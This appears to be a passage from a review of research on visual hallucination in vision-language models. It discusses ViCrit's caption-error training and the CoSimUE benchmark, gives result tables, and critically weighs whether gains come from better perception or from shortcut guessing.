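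Reinforcement training needs a score that software can calculate reliably, and a free description of 200 words is hard to score. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training the model to find an error in a caption rather than write a description. GPT-4 changes one short phrase in a long, human-written caption so that it no longer fits the picture, and the model has to find the phrase and copy it out. The model earns 0.9 points for a match and 0.1 for using the right format.

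For each caption, the model produces several answers, and training makes the ones that score above the average more likely. Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL in this way, from a collection of 875,000 altered captions. They then tested the models on 607 new captions that people had altered and checked. The table shows how often each model found the error, in percent:

| Type of error | 7B: before | 7B: after | 72B: before | 72B: after |
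|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 24 | 46 | 36 | 49 |
| Material | 40 | 69 | 58 | 71 |
| Condition | 13 | 32 | 38 | 39 |
| Object | 30 | 48 | 58 | 60 |
| Position | 10 | 6 | 28 | 17 |
| Text in the picture | 46 | 22 | 54 | 25 |
| All eight types | 22 | 36 | 42 | 43 |

("Condition" is broader than state, because it includes actions and facial expressions. The two types not shown are number and shape, and both models improved on them.)

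This controlled experiment has separate results for colour and material. Training raised the number of errors the smaller model found from 19 to 37 of 80 for colour, and from 19 to 33 of 48 for material.

But a model can also improve without better perception. Since every caption contains exactly one error, it can learn which kinds of phrases GPT-4 tends to change. If GPT-4 usually changes colours and materials, a model that learns to pick those words will find more of those errors and miss more errors in position and text. Both models did get worse at position and text errors, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an uneven mix of errors in the training data. For the 72B model, these losses cancelled nearly all of the gains.

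Running the test without the pictures would show how much of the improvement comes from such guessing. Every caption in the test also contains an error, so the test never penalizes a model for treating a true attribute as suspect.

Some evidence suggests that the training helps with other tasks. The share of descriptions with a false object fell from 28.0% to 25.2% for the smaller model and from 26.4% to 21.0% for the larger one. Average scores on eight general benchmarks rose by 2.4 and 3.4 points. These results make pure guessing an unlikely explanation, but they do not include a count of false colours or materials in the models' own descriptions. Planted errors are also much easier to find than real ones, as DetailVerifyBench showed.

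### Larger models and sharper encoders

He and colleagues used their benchmark, CoSimUE (May 2026), to compare many released models by their design. Its pairs of original and edited pictures are of two kinds. In co-occurrence pairs, the edit works against expectations about which objects appear together. In similarity pairs, small random edits test whether a model confuses things that look alike. The table shows the change in pair accuracy, in points:

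| Change | Co-occurrence pairs | Similarity pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6: language model from 7B to 13B | +1.48 | 0.00 |
| BLIP-2: larger language model | +1.34 | −12.25 |
| InstructBLIP: larger language model | +14.79 | +11.56 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: higher-resolution encoder | +1.20 | +3.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B to LLaVA-1.6-7B | +26.04 | +24.14 |

He and colleagues conclude that a larger language model helps slightly with co-occurrence and that a better encoder helps with similarity. The first and fourth rows fit this, but the differences are tiny. The published percentages imply 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 similarity pairs, so the 1.48-point gain on co-occurrence is five pairs and the 3.12-point gain on similarity is five or six.

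The other rows show mixed results for model size. In the paper's tables, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 34.9% and 47.7% on the two kinds of pair, while LLaVA-1.5-13B scores only 28.9% and 35.6%, a comparison the paper doesn't make.

Comparisons between released models can't isolate causes, because the models rarely differ in only one respect. LLaVA-1.6 has a higher resolution and better instruction data than LLaVA-1.5, and its large gain could come from either or both. GLM-4.5 had the best scores overall, which He and colleagues attribute to its deeper network, larger number of attention heads and component for locating objects, but its training data could explain the result just as well. The encoder comparison is closer to a controlled experiment, because the language model stays the same.

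CoSimUE also provides little evidence about attributes specifically, because its edits mostly insert, remove or swap objects. A few questions involve a colour, such as whether there is a red light, but He and colleagues don't score them separately.

Other results on objects are also inconsistent. Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA with language models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on the same data. Accuracy on POPE's hardest questions rose with size, from 57% to 64% to 66%, but the share of descriptions with a false object was 82% for both the smallest and the largest models. On POPEv2, larger versions of Qwen2-VL did worse. The version with 2 billion parameters identified 6% of the covered objects as visible, compared with 22% for the 7 billion version and 36% for the 72 billion version.

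Size seems to help more with finding planted attribute errors. Wang and colleagues tested a small and a large version of four open model families without further training. The large version found more colour errors in every family, with gains from 2.5 points for Molmo to 12.5 for Qwen2.5-VL. It found more material errors in three families and the same number in Molmo. These are again released models, so the versions may differ in more than size. A larger language model may also simply be better at checking a long caption phrase by phrase and copying out the right words.
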